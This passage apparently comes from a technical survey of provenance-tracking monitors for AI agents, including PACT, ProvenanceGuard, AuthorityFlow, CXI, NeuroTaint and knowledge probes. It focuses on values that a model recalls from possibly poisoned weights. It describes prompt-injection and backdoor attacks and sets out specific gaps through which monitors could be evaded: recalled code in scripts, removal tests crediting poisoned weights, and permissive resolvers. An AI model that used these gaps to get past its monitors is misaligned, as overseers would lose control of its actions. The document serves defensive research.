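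Kairos recovers most of the lost usefulness by letting its oracle approve values that have no trusted source. In the tests without attacks, the oracle refused only one of the actions it reviewed. But each approval is an endorsement by another language model. When GPT-4.1 is both agent and oracle, any false address the agent has learned is also in the oracle's weights. Using a different model as the oracle may help, but models trained on much of the same web can share the same false facts.

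The oracle may also favour the wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues tested four models as judges of tool inputs, hiding the source of the correct value and leaving a wrong value visible. The judges scored the correct value above the wrong one only about 27% to 40% of the time. An oracle with the same bias might reject an address the model correctly remembers and approve one that a hostile page supplies. Kairos gives its oracle the source of each value, which these judges lacked, so the effect may be smaller there.

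A person can act as the oracle instead, or the operator can put a list of approved addresses in the policy. A poisoned model can still choose the wrong address from that list, but it can't add one to it.

### What permissions and sandboxes leave open

A designer might argue that tight enough permissions make this labelling unnecessary. An agent that can't reach the internet can't upload a file to a scammer, whatever it remembers. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script, would fail in a sandbox that connects only to approved sites. The sandbox would block the download whether the command came from an email, a web page or the weights.

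This is a strong argument for permissions, and they should come first because they work even when the labels are wrong. But an agent needs some permissions to do its job, and a poisoned model can use those same permissions to do harm. An upload tool that accepts any address can send the expense file to the wrong one. An agent with permission to edit code can add a security flaw. Kairos doesn't assess harm done by the agent's reply alone, so a model could still give the user a scammer's address to visit.

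Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured some of this remaining harm in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They built 13 tasks with 12 tools, including some that control industrial equipment, and compared four monitors. A simple list of allowed tools let through 27 of the 33 attack variants that worked without a defence. The strictest monitor, which granted only the specific actions each task needed, let through one.

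They then ran the tasks with two small open models. With the strictest monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent put a false report about pressure in a file it was supposed to write. In a simulation of a fully compromised model, 23.1% of attacks succeeded, through false reports and through phishing links in emails the agent had permission to send. Stricter checks on the tool inputs can't prevent these attacks, because the harm is in the content.

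Aljumaily and colleagues rate the average harm in that simulation at only 0.69 out of 10, but they score the tool and ignore what the agent writes with it. Every file write gets a 3, even if the agent writes that a dangerous pressure is normal.

Human review reduced the harm to 0.26 in the same simulation, which assumed the reviewers' error rate instead of measuring it. The monitor sent low-risk actions, such as file writes, for review only after the agent had read untrusted content. A poisoned model could write its false report before reading any untrusted content, and no reviewer would see it.

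## Setting trust by what each argument does

A designer can decide separately for each input whether to accept what the model recalls. Refusing everything it recalls stops a lot of useful work, but a scammer's address gets through if the system accepts everything. When the agent sends the expense file to Ostrey, it could write the covering note from memory, since a mistake there does little harm, but take the address only from a source the monitor can check.

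### Different rules for the recipient and the message

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* turns this idea into a monitor called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts). In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient.

The paper proves that a monitor that makes one decision about the whole call must fail in one of two cases. If it blocks emails that draw on web pages, it blocks the summary. If it allows them, it also allows an email whose recipient came from a hostile page. The paper counts FIDES among these monitors, which is a little unfair, because FIDES can already apply separate rules to the recipient and the body. PACT contributes a general system for writing such rules.

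Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles. The role determines how much trust the argument needs.

| Role | Examples | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | Trusted, or user for some tools |
| Credential | Password, secret key | Trusted |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External |
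| Selector | Identifier or filter that picks out an object | Set for each tool, conservatively |
| Control | Flag or mode such as "overwrite" | Set for each tool, conservatively |

PACT has four trust levels instead of two. From highest to lowest, the levels are "trusted" (constants from the agent's own framework), "user" (what the user typed), "tool output" (structured results from internal tools) and "external" (web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services).

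Every value carries a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩. O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its trust level, and B is the set of obligations, meaning checks that still have to happen. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps every source and obligation and takes the lower trust level. Before a call runs, the monitor tests each argument v against its contract:

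τ(v) ≥ τ_min  
O(v) ∩ F = ∅  
B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

The value must have at least the minimum trust, and none of its sources may be on the contract's forbidden list F. Every check that the value still needs, or that the contract requires (R), must also be complete. If any argument fails a test, the monitor blocks the whole call.

At PACT's most detailed level, a trusted procedure can clear a value's failed test by issuing a certificate. The certificate lists the test, the procedure, the roles it applies to and the highest trust level it can give the value. For example, if the user confirms an address that failed the trust test for a target, a certificate can let the agent upload to that address, but the agent still can't use the same text as a command. The value also keeps its original sources, so the certificate is a limited form of endorsement.

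### Where PACT puts a value with no known source

None of the four trust levels describes the weights. The treatment of recalled knowledge therefore depends on PACT's resolver, the program that works out where each argument came from. It goes through these steps in order:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that tag.
2. If it exactly matches a field or identifier in an earlier tool result, it gets the tag of that result.
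3. If it is a high-confidence transformation of known values, it gets their merged tag.
4. If its origin is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, it gets a low-trust tag.
5. Otherwise, a language model classifies the origin, and the resolver chooses the more cautious label if the model isn't confident.

A remembered address for Ostrey that matches nothing in the context reaches step 4. Its trust is low and a target needs user-level trust, so the monitor blocks the upload. A covering note written from memory reaches step 5, where the classifier's answer hardly matters because content can have any trust level. PACT has no label for recalled knowledge, but it therefore treats such knowledge as untrusted for the address and acceptable for the note.

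Step 3 could let a remembered address through. The user's request contains the name "Ostrey", and the model may write an address built from that name. A permissive resolver could treat the address as a transformation of the user's words and give it the user's level of trust. The paper describes this step only as heuristics for high-confidence transformations, so anyone copying the design should make sure that turning a name into an address doesn't count as one.

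Flags are another weak spot. They aren't among the paper's examples of authority-bearing roles, which are targets, commands and credentials, so if the model sets "overwrite" to true from memory, the resolver may leave the decision to the classifier in step 5. A contract can't forbid recalled flags either, because PACT doesn't include the weights among its sources. A designer could add the weights as a source and forbid that source for any flag that can destroy data.

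### What the tests of PACT found

The researchers first tested the rule alone, giving the monitor the correct origin of every value. In 17 scenarios involving email, files, code and calendars, PACT allowed all nine legitimate actions and blocked all eight attacks. Their simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only three legitimate actions. Their version of FIDES allowed six legitimate actions but missed five attacks. These results show that the rule works when its labels are right. They are weaker evidence about the rival systems, because the researchers reimplemented only the basic mechanism of each and built the scenarios around the distinction PACT makes.

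The AgentDojo tests were more realistic. Software generated 74 contracts from the tools' descriptions, and the resolver inferred the origins, with some errors. On the three strongest models, both PACT and CaMeL stopped all 27 attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks that failed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 |
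| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 |

PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL and 4 to 13 points fewer than the unprotected agent. This is good evidence that separate rules for each argument recover some of the tasks lost under CaMeL. The evidence on security is limited, because on two of the models only one attack succeeded against the unprotected agent.

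In controlled scenarios, PACT's monitor still stopped every attack when roles were removed, but the share of legitimate tasks it allowed fell from 100% to 40%. When the record of sources from earlier steps was removed instead, it allowed every legitimate task but stopped only 80% of the attacks. The missed attacks passed a value from a web page through an intermediate tool, for example to summarise it, which made the value look like ordinary tool output. The full version blocked these attacks because it kept the web page in the value's set of sources.

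That record doesn't cover training data. PACT blocks a remembered address because it has no source, so it would block the correct one too.

### A harmful call made of trusted values

PACT does not cover attacks in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills its arguments with trusted constants. In the paper, the attacker can only write text that tools return, which is dangerous mainly because it can change an argument. Poisoned weights can also make the model tend to take a particular action.

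PACT would probably stop the download command that Hu and colleagues planted, because it contains an address that the user never typed and fills an argument that has the command role. It would not stop the backdoor that makes a database agent delete rows when a request contains the word "update", if the delete tool takes only a table name and a row number and the user gave both. Each argument would match the user's words and pass. The harm comes from the agent's choice to delete instead of update, and PACT records the origins of arguments but not of that choice.

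To cover this case, a monitor has to check whether the user authorised the action itself. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into permissions limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and time. Nothing the model writes can create or widen a permission. If the request permits only an update, the monitor refuses the deletion, whether the idea came from an email or from the model's weights.

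The permission check also matters for values the model recalls. PACE traces paths from untrusted sources to each call, but when an argument matches no known value, PACE records it as a new entry with no history. Unless the operator marks such entries as untrusted, PACE finds no path from an untrusted source to a remembered address, and only the permission check can catch it. The paper's proof about these paths excludes text the model has recomposed if that text has no recorded source.

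With GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDojo, PACE cut the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 100% to 8.1%, while task completion fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. When Li and colleagues tested the parts of PACE separately, the permission check provided most of the protection. However, they wrote the policies for each benchmark in advance, and none of the attacks they tested came from poisoned weights. An agent that takes arbitrary requests would need software that can write the permissions reliably.

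Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, takes a similar approach with a system called CXI. For each call, the agent needs a single-use permission that specifies the operation, the budget and the number of retries. This also covers repeated calls, which checks on arguments miss because an agent that makes an approved payment twice uses the correct arguments both times.

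### Exempting some arguments or demanding evidence for each

PACT's roles divide arguments by the harm they can do, while *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) divides them by whether the model is supposed to invent them. The paper's monitor, ProvenanceGuard, is for agents that misunderstand the user, with no attacker involved. A "derivable" argument, such as a recipient, should follow from the user's request or an earlier tool result. The agent is meant to compose a "generative" argument, such as the body of an email, so ProvenanceGuard exempts it from this requirement.

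For an assignment a of values to derivable arguments, the condition is

for every (p, v) in a, there is some evidence e such that DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

where p is the argument and v is its value. The value doesn't have to appear word for word. If the user says they owe two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 follows from that. A language model reads the tool's description, decides which arguments are derivable, and then looks for the evidence.

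ProvenanceGuard should block a remembered address for Ostrey, because nothing in the context supports it. But if the agent had read a scammer's address on a web page, that page would count as evidence and the upload could go ahead. The check gives an agent a reason to look things up instead of guessing, but it doesn't show that the source is trustworthy.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asks a model to judge the action, using 11 models for each method. On records that mostly involved vague requests, ProvenanceGuard let through 2.1% of wrong actions, compared with 44.3% for the single prompt. On records that better represent wrong tools and arguments, it let through 18.7%, compared with 32.4%, and individual models ranged from 0.3% to 51.0%. The second result is more relevant to recalled addresses. An error rate that depends so much on the checking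 model is hard to treat as a security guarantee.

Unlike PACT, ProvenanceGuard also checks whether the agent's choice of tool suits its current step, but it takes the description of that step from the agent's own plan. If a poisoned model plans to "remove the outdated rows", the delete tool would suit that step. She et al. acknowledge that an action can fit a plan that is itself wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, are stricter about evidence. Their system, AuthorityFlow, addresses attacks that leave the agent's action unchanged and alter one of its arguments, for example by putting a false account number in a message about a payment the user really wants to make. Before it examines the agent's values, AuthorityFlow decides which parts of the available information may settle which facts in this task. A protected payee record may settle the account number,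 for example, while the text of a message may not. It then breaks each important argument into the facts behind it and accepts a fact f with evidence E only if

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f)

S means that the evidence supports the fact, and Auth means that every source of the evidence is allowed to settle it. Every fact behind an argument must pass both tests. A scammer's web page now fails Auth, and a remembered address fails S because there is no evidence for it. Auth alone would let the remembered address through, because a rule about every source is trivially true when there are no sources.

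The test for support relies on a language model, which may have learned the same false address as the agent. The choice of model affects the results even for ordinary attacks. On 144 test cases with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate from 93.1% to 9.0% with Qwen also as the checker, but only to 24.3% with Llama-3.3-70B as the checker. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 90.3% to 82.6% with Qwen as the checker. Every attack came through outside content, so the tests don't show how often AuthorityFlow would catch a recalled value.

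### When the content is code

All three systems depend on separating the arguments that determine what an action does from those that only supply its content. Code does both. Suppose the user asks the agent to write a script that totals the March expenses, save it as a file and run it. The model writes the script from memory and includes a line that sends the figures to an address it also remembers.

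The table applies each system's published rules to this script and to simpler cases. The papers did not test these recalled values.

| What the model recalls | PACT | ProvenanceGuard | AuthorityFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload address | Blocks it, unless the resolver ties it to the user's words | Blocks it for lack of evidence | Blocks it for lack of evidence |
| Fact in a covering note | Allows it as content | Exempts it | Blocks it only if the note counts as an important argument |
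| Script saved to a file | Allows it if the file's text has the content role | Exempts it | Blocks it only if the file's text counts as an important argument |
| Command passed to a shell | Blocks it | Depends on whether the checker treats commands as derivable | Blocks it if the command counts as an important argument |

PACT would block a recalled command passed directly to the shell, but allow the same command inside a saved script. Running the script is a separate call, which PACT can also allow because the command may be just the file name the user supplied. The address inside the script is never an argument. ProvenanceGuard has the same gap, and She and colleagues state that drafted code needs another kind of check. AuthorityFlow can require evidence for the script, but useful new code rarely has a source that supports each line. AuthorityFlow's benchmark covers banking, messaging,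 travel and office tasks, where this problem hardly comes up.

Santos-Grueiro found this gap in a small test on a code repository. An approximation of argument-level checking stopped four of six unsafe actions but missed a hostile patch (a set of changes to existing files) and an unauthorised retry. CXI stopped all six. It treats patches, scripts, database queries and configuration files as "effect-bearing", meaning they need permission for what they would do, whatever their source.

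For a patch, CXI computes which files would change, and how, from a particular version of the repository. A validator then checks the change against a policy. For example, it rejects patches that write outside the permitted paths, turn off automated tests or add code that runs during installation. If the patch changes after approval, the approval no longer applies. In 400 tests with coding agents, no unauthorised change got through, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks.

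Because this check doesn't depend on where the code came from, it should work for recalled code too, even though Santos-Grueiro assumes that the attacker doesn't control the weights. But the check only enforces what the validator can recognise. If the policy allows changes to the expense script, and the model writes a patch with a subtle error that pays one supplier twice, the patch is still within its permissions.

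A monitor can also watch what code does as it runs. Kim and colleagues chose this approach for Flowsh, a command shell for agents, because nobody can reliably predict the effects of a shell command from its text. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records the files and network sites it reads, and joins their labels to the label of the agent's context. It holds back file changes until the command finishes and checks network requests before they leave. On everyday office tasks, it asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a loose sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe.

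However, Flowsh trusts the model, which matters when the agent recalls a command. In the paper's main example, a hostile PDF contains an instruction to install a software package. The PDF makes the context untrusted, so Flowsh asks the user before the package can change protected files. If the model recalls the same package name in a clean conversation, the installation can proceed without Flowsh asking the user. This happens when everything else the command reads is trusted, because the example configuration labels package repositories trusted. An attacker could exploit this by registering a package name that models tend to invent.

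Kim and colleagues suggest stricter policies for backdoors and invented facts, such as removing the rule that lets a trusted context send secret data anywhere. That would catch a package that tries to leak the expense figures, but not one that only alters files. Labelling package repositories untrusted would bring back the question about protected files, but it would also be asked for harmless packages. Kim and colleagues did not test either change.

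### Who decides what an argument does

Setting trust by what each argument does lets an agent use much of what its model knows. The agent can explain a tax rule in a note, draft a report or suggest a file format, and the monitor intervenes only when a recalled value would direct an action. But somebody has to decide the role of every argument, and a mistake can defeat the whole scheme.

Some roles are hard to assign. An argument named "query" is harmless content in one tool and a command that deletes records in another. The body of an email can also direct an action if it contains a payment link that the model remembered wrongly. PACT treats the link as content, but for the person reading the email, it determines where a payment goes.

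PACT tested its monitor with incorrect roles. The monitor still stopped 94.5% of attacks when 10% of the roles were changed at random, but only 40% when every target was mislabelled as content. Consistent errors are therefore more dangerous than random ones, and software that writes contracts from tool descriptions is likely to make them because it applies the same rules each time. PACT's software chose the right role 87.1% of the time on 20 real tools.

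People make these mistakes too. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for CXI's own tests, which covered 149 arguments and other fields across 24 operations, and found 18 problems, half of them serious. For example, policies treated code as ordinary data and accepted approvals written in plain language. The final policies no longer have these problems, but a team that skips such an audit would probably leave similar gaps.

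A designer can make the file-writing problem easier by splitting the tool in two. PACT gives each argument of a tool a fixed role, so with a single file-writing tool, a shopping list and a start-up script get the same role. Instead, one tool can save notes to a folder where nothing runs, with its text in the content role, and another can save code, with its text in the command role. The agent could then write notes freely from memory, but would need the user's approval or a certificate from a validator to save a recalled script.

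## Telling whether a value came from the weights or the context

A rule that treats recalled values differently from copied ones works only if the monitor can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues want an agent's records to link each source to the argument it supplied, the tool's output and whatever later used that output. A recalled value would have no source link, but the software may also fail to find the source of a copied value, so a missing link doesn't prove recall.

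### Matching the text

The simplest method searches everything the agent has received for the exact value. This takes little compute and needs no model, but it misses any value the model has rewritten. Very short values produce false matches because they appear in almost any text, so one check in *Agent-Sentry* ignores values under three characters.

*Ghost in the Agent* adds two refinements in NeuroTaint, a program that audits an agent's log after a run. It appends a random marker to the text a tool returns. If the marker appears in a later tool call, the text almost certainly reached that call. NeuroTaint also measures partial overlap:

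overlap = length of longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. NeuroTaint normally reports a match at 0.15 or above.

A threshold that low is reasonable for finding untrusted sources, where a spurious match only causes a false alarm, but it would be dangerous for finding trusted ones. Suppose the model recalls the address "ostrey.example" and the user's request contains the name "Ostrey". At least five of the address's 14 characters appear in the request in order, so the overlap is at least 0.36. A monitor using this threshold would attribute the address to the user, who never typed it.

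An exact match with the context doesn't prove copying either, since the value may also be in the weights. This hardly matters for an address. If the user typed Ostrey's address as the destination, the upload is allowed whether the model copied the address or recalled it.

### Comparing the meaning

To find reworded content, NeuroTaint turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close two lists are. It also splits long pages into chunks so that harmless paragraphs don't hide a hostile one. NeuroTaint caught 75 of the 85 test scenarios that depended on this kind of evidence.

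But two texts can share a subject without one influencing the other. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output resembled an untrusted source but didn't derive from it. Comparing meaning also works poorly for addresses, because a scammer's address may differ from Ostrey's by one letter, and a method that ignores differences in wording could easily treat the two as the same.

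### Asking a model

PACT uses a language model to classify the origins that its exact matches and simple rules leave unclear. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* reports that the whole procedure inferred the right origin 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. If that rate applied independently to each argument, PACT would get all three origins right in only 46% of three-argument calls. Some errors just block harmless calls, but the most important remaining error in the paper is more serious because it treats a tool's output as more trustworthy than it is.

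*Agent-Sentry* has the agent itself name the sources of each argument and mark the value "verbatim", "derived" or "generated". The "generated" mark is close to a label for recall. One of the system's detectors warns if the agent marks a sensitive value "generated" but never did so for that argument in harmless runs.

The paper acknowledges that these reports are not always reliable, so the software checks some of them. For example, it searches untrusted text for values that the agent attributes to the user. But the agent might mark an address recalled from the weights as "derived" from the user's request, which names Ostrey, and the detector that checks sources would pass it. A later check compares new recipients and account numbers with values from earlier harmless runs, but it leaves out web addresses because they change too often. *Agent-Sentry* also assumes that the underlying model is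 trustworthy, so it was not built to find planted facts.

### Removing part of the context

A removal test takes out part of the context and checks whether the output changes. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses one to reduce label creep. If the model would have written much the same response without the untrusted documents, the response doesn't need their label.

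They measure the change with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the response. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean it was less sure. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and all the documents. Give the response the join of the documents' labels.
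2. Pick a more trusted label and drop every document that is less trusted than that.
3. Compute the perplexity of the same response with the remaining documents. If it has risen by no more than a tolerance λ, accept the new label and try labels that are more trusted still.
4. When no further label passes, run the model again on the documents that remain, and return the new response with the accepted label.

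With only the labels T and U, this comes down to one comparison, with and without the untrusted documents.

The last step provides the security guarantee, because the model writes the new response without the untrusted documents. An attacker might still fool the perplexity test, but a mistake in that test can only make the answer worse. It can't put an untrusted document's words into an answer labelled T.

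Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and compared it with asking the model which documents had mattered.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Removal | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found exactly the right sets of documents among 14 | 7 billion | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| Found exactly the right sets of documents among 14 | 70 billion | 85.9% | 12.7% |
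| Improved the label where possible, news articles | 7 billion | 56.7% | Not reported |
| Improved the label where possible, news articles | 70 billion | 39.3% | Not reported |
| Improved the label where possible, agent conversations | 7 billion | 85% | 45% |
| Improved the label where possible, agent conversations | 70 billion | 95% | 80% |

The agent test had only 20 conversations where a better label was possible, so 85% means 17 conversations. Asking the model worked much better with the larger model, and a current model might narrow the gap further. Asking would still offer no guarantee, because an attacker's text can also influence what the model says influenced it.

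### NeuroTaint's removal test

NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a tool call: explicit influence, implicit influence, and "asynchronous provenance reuse", in which the source's content enters stored memory and influences a call in a later session.

NeuroTaint tracks content through memory by saving each source label with the stored text and restoring it when the agent retrieves that text. It then compares text and meaning, and uses a removal test only if neither comparison finds a flow. The test replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found," and a judge model predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports implicit influence. The test takes one extra query per source, but it relies on the judge's prediction because the agent does not run again.

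The researchers also built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from an untrusted source. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows found, and 1 is perfect. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 implicit flows.

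The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because *Ghost in the Agent* designed the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that its tool is built to detect. FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to block actions that untrusted data could have influenced, so it will flag some cases where the data had no effect. On InjecAgent, whose labels record unsafe actions instead of flows, the two were almost equal, at 0.994 and 0.993 in the basic setting.

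### When removal credits the weights

A removal test can take away documents but not the weights. If the model still gives the same value without the documents, it didn't need them, and the weights are the obvious remaining source. That isn't a reason to trust the value if someone may have poisoned the weights.

Suppose the agent reads an untrusted web page that gives a scammer's address for Ostrey, and the model writes that address. The table shows the results of Siddiqui and colleagues' test for a clean model and for one that learned the same false address in training. The probabilities are invented, and λ is 0.2, the value they used for agent conversations.

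| Model | Probability of each token with the page | Without the page | Rise in perplexity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 − 1.25 = 8.75 | U |
| Poisoned | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.43 − 1.25 = 0.18 | T |

The poison changes the label from U to T. The algorithm then runs the poisoned model again without the page, and the model will probably write the scammer's address from memory. The guarantee still holds, because no untrusted document supplied the new answer. But the more permissive rule allows an upload that the monitor would have blocked under the ordinary join rule, where the page would have made the address untrusted.

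Siddiqui and colleagues present a related effect as an advantage. If a trusted source also contains the information from an untrusted one, the response can take the trusted label, so the trusted source has in effect endorsed the information. In the example, the information is also in the weights, but nobody has decided that they are a trusted source.

A purely recalled answer also gets T when the context contains no documents, because the join of an empty set of labels is the most trusted label available. The paper doesn't discuss this case. Its threat model covers attackers who tamper with documents or tools, not with training data.

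TaintBench uses the same assumption in its scoring. In six scenarios, the model could have produced the output from its training alone, and the benchmark counts "no flow" as the right answer. NeuroTaint gave that answer in five of the six and FIDES in three. "No flow" is correct if the only question is whether the web page influenced the call. But a designer who takes it to mean "safe" would approve an address that an attacker had planted in the training data.

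The methods therefore differ a good deal in how they treat a planted address. The table applies their published rules to two cases the papers did not test.

| Method | The model recalls the false address and nothing in the context contains it | An untrusted page the agent has read also contains it |
|---|---|---|
| PACT's origin inference | Low trust, unless it treats the address as a transformation of the user's words | Low trust |
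| *Agent-Sentry* | May warn if the agent marks it "generated", may pass it if "derived" | Finds the match with untrusted text and treats it as a sign of attack |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Trusted, if the context has no untrusted documents or they make little difference | Trusted, if the model predicts it almost as well without the page |
| NeuroTaint | No alarm, unless another untrusted source seems to have prompted the call | Alarm, because it compares the text before trying removal |

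NeuroTaint catches the address in the last column only because of the order of its checks. Removal alone would miss it, because when two sources are each sufficient to produce a value, removing either one changes nothing. The weights can always be the second source. The paper does handle sources that jointly cause a call.

A removal test is safer if a monitor uses it only to find more untrusted sources, never to approve a value. If the model still produces an address after every document is removed, the monitor can record "weights" as the source and apply its rule for recalled values. It should first search the trusted text for an exact match, because otherwise it would also reject an address that the user typed and the model happened to know.

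### When untrusted text triggers what the model knows

Sometimes a value depends on both the context and the weights. For example, poisoned training data may teach a model to output a download command when it sees a rare string. A support ticket can then trigger the command by containing that string, without containing any part of the command itself. Comparing the wording or meaning of the ticket and the command would find no match.

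Removing the ticket should work here if the same model runs again, because the ticket contains the trigger and the command should disappear without it. NeuroTaint's judge may do worse because it is predicting the behaviour of another model. A judge without the backdoor probably won't connect a meaningless string with a download. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could do the scoring for a larger one, but this would have the same weakness. Their final rerun would still protect the user if it used the original model and left out the ticket.

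If the trigger is a company name that the user typed, removing every untrusted document does not remove the trigger. The model still produces the command, which then gets the label T.

A value can depend on both the context and the weights even without a backdoor. Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with an email from a stranger, and the email says to send the expense file to Ostrey but gives no address. The email determines which address the model recalls, and the weights supply it. A removal test would probably attribute the address to the email and label it U, which is the cautious result. But if the user then confirms that Ostrey is the right firm, a system might raise both the email and the address to T, even though the user approved only the name and never saw the address. To prevent this, the record has to list both the email and the weights as sources, and an endorsement of one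 must not cover the other.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of recall in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing each token. To train a detector, they need examples where they know the answer's source. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts that contradict the model's knowledge. The prompt might state that Paris is the capital of Italy and then ask about Paris. An answer of "Italy" came from the context, and "France" came from the weights. This method can't separate the two sources when they agree, as they do when a fact planted in the training data also appears on a hostile page.

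Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by making only one source available at a time. They tested whether each model could name people, places and other entities from Wikipedia passages without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to copy it. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states:

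p(recalled) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a weighted average of the hidden states from the model's layers, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability.

The probes were tested on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the scores below are F1 averaged over the recalled and copied classes.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia examples, best probe for each model | 0.95 to 0.96 |
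| Two other question sets, accuracy | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Context that contradicts the model's knowledge | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Right answer appears in an unrelated passage, simple probe | 0.724 |
| Right answer appears in an unrelated passage, more complex probe | 0.541 |

Some of the probe's accuracy on Wikipedia may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67. The probe still scored much higher.

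The main experiments include no attacker. The test with an unrelated passage comes closest to an attack, because anyone who controls a web page can put a chosen string on it. In that test, the more complex probe did little better than guessing. Brink and colleagues also used ordinary facts, not planted ones. Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts often behave like genuine knowledge, so a probe may well classify them as recalled, but nobody has shown this for these probes.

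Probes could still help where removal tests fail. When both the context and the weights contained the answer, the probe attributed it to the context 87.1% of the time. If a hostile page and poisoned weights give the same address for Ostrey, a probe might attribute the address to the context even though a removal test would clear it. The probe wouldn't show which item in the context supplied the address, so the monitor would still need to match the text.

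Like a scan for triggers, a probe needs access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own probe. Brink and colleagues report that their probe works on short factual answers but struggles with text that has no clear entity, which would include most scripts and plans. Even a perfect probe would give the same result for Ostrey's real address and a planted one, because both would come from the weights.

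## Labelling earlier turns and conversation summaries

Once the model writes a recalled address in a reply, the address becomes part of the conversation. If the agent needs it later, the model can copy it from that reply, and a monitor that searches the context for the address will find it there. A system that refuses recalled values can therefore accept one after a single turn, unless it labels the value when the model first writes it and keeps that label.

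### What an earlier reply can contain

An earlier reply has the role "assistant", which identifies its author but not where its content came from. A single paragraph of a reply can combine the user's words, a paraphrase of a hostile web page and something from the model's weights.

The role can also be wrong. Between calls to the model, the surrounding program stores the conversation, and anyone who can write to that store can change an assistant message or add one the model never wrote.

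Suppose the user asks the agent to find out how bookkeepers like to receive expenses and then send the March file to Ostrey. The agent reads a public web page and replies with four sentences. The user then tells it to go ahead. The table labels each sentence of these three turns, assuming the monitor trusts both the user and the model as authors and can trace every influence.

| Sentence | Author | Label by author | What influenced it | Label by influence |
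|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | User | T | The user | T |
| Reply: the user wants to send the March file to Ostrey | Model | T | The user's request | T |
| Reply: bookkeepers prefer one line per receipt | Model | T | The web page | U |
| Reply: Ostrey's upload address | Model | T | The name in the request, and the weights | The label of the weights |
| Reply: the agent will reformat the file and upload it there | Model | T | The request, the web page and the weights | U |
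| The user's go-ahead | User | T | The user, after reading the reply | T |

Labelling by author marks the whole reply as trusted, including the advice from a stranger's web page. Labelling by influence gives each sentence its own label, but few monitors can trace influence for each sentence. Under the ordinary join rule, the whole reply is untrusted (U) because the page was in the context when the model wrote it. This does little harm for the sentence that restates the request, since the monitor still has the user's own message.

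The go-ahead is harder to interpret because it is trusted, since the user wrote it, but contains no address. The monitor should count it as an endorsement of the remembered address only if the program showed the user that exact address. Kairos, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built, would still defer the upload, because neither the go-ahead nor the model's reply adds the address to its trusted set.

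### Where OpenAI's rules place the model's own messages

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked the platform first, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. The list did not include the model's own messages. It also required the model to treat quoted text in any message as information, not as instructions. This rule would cover an email quoted in an earlier reply, but not one paraphrased there.

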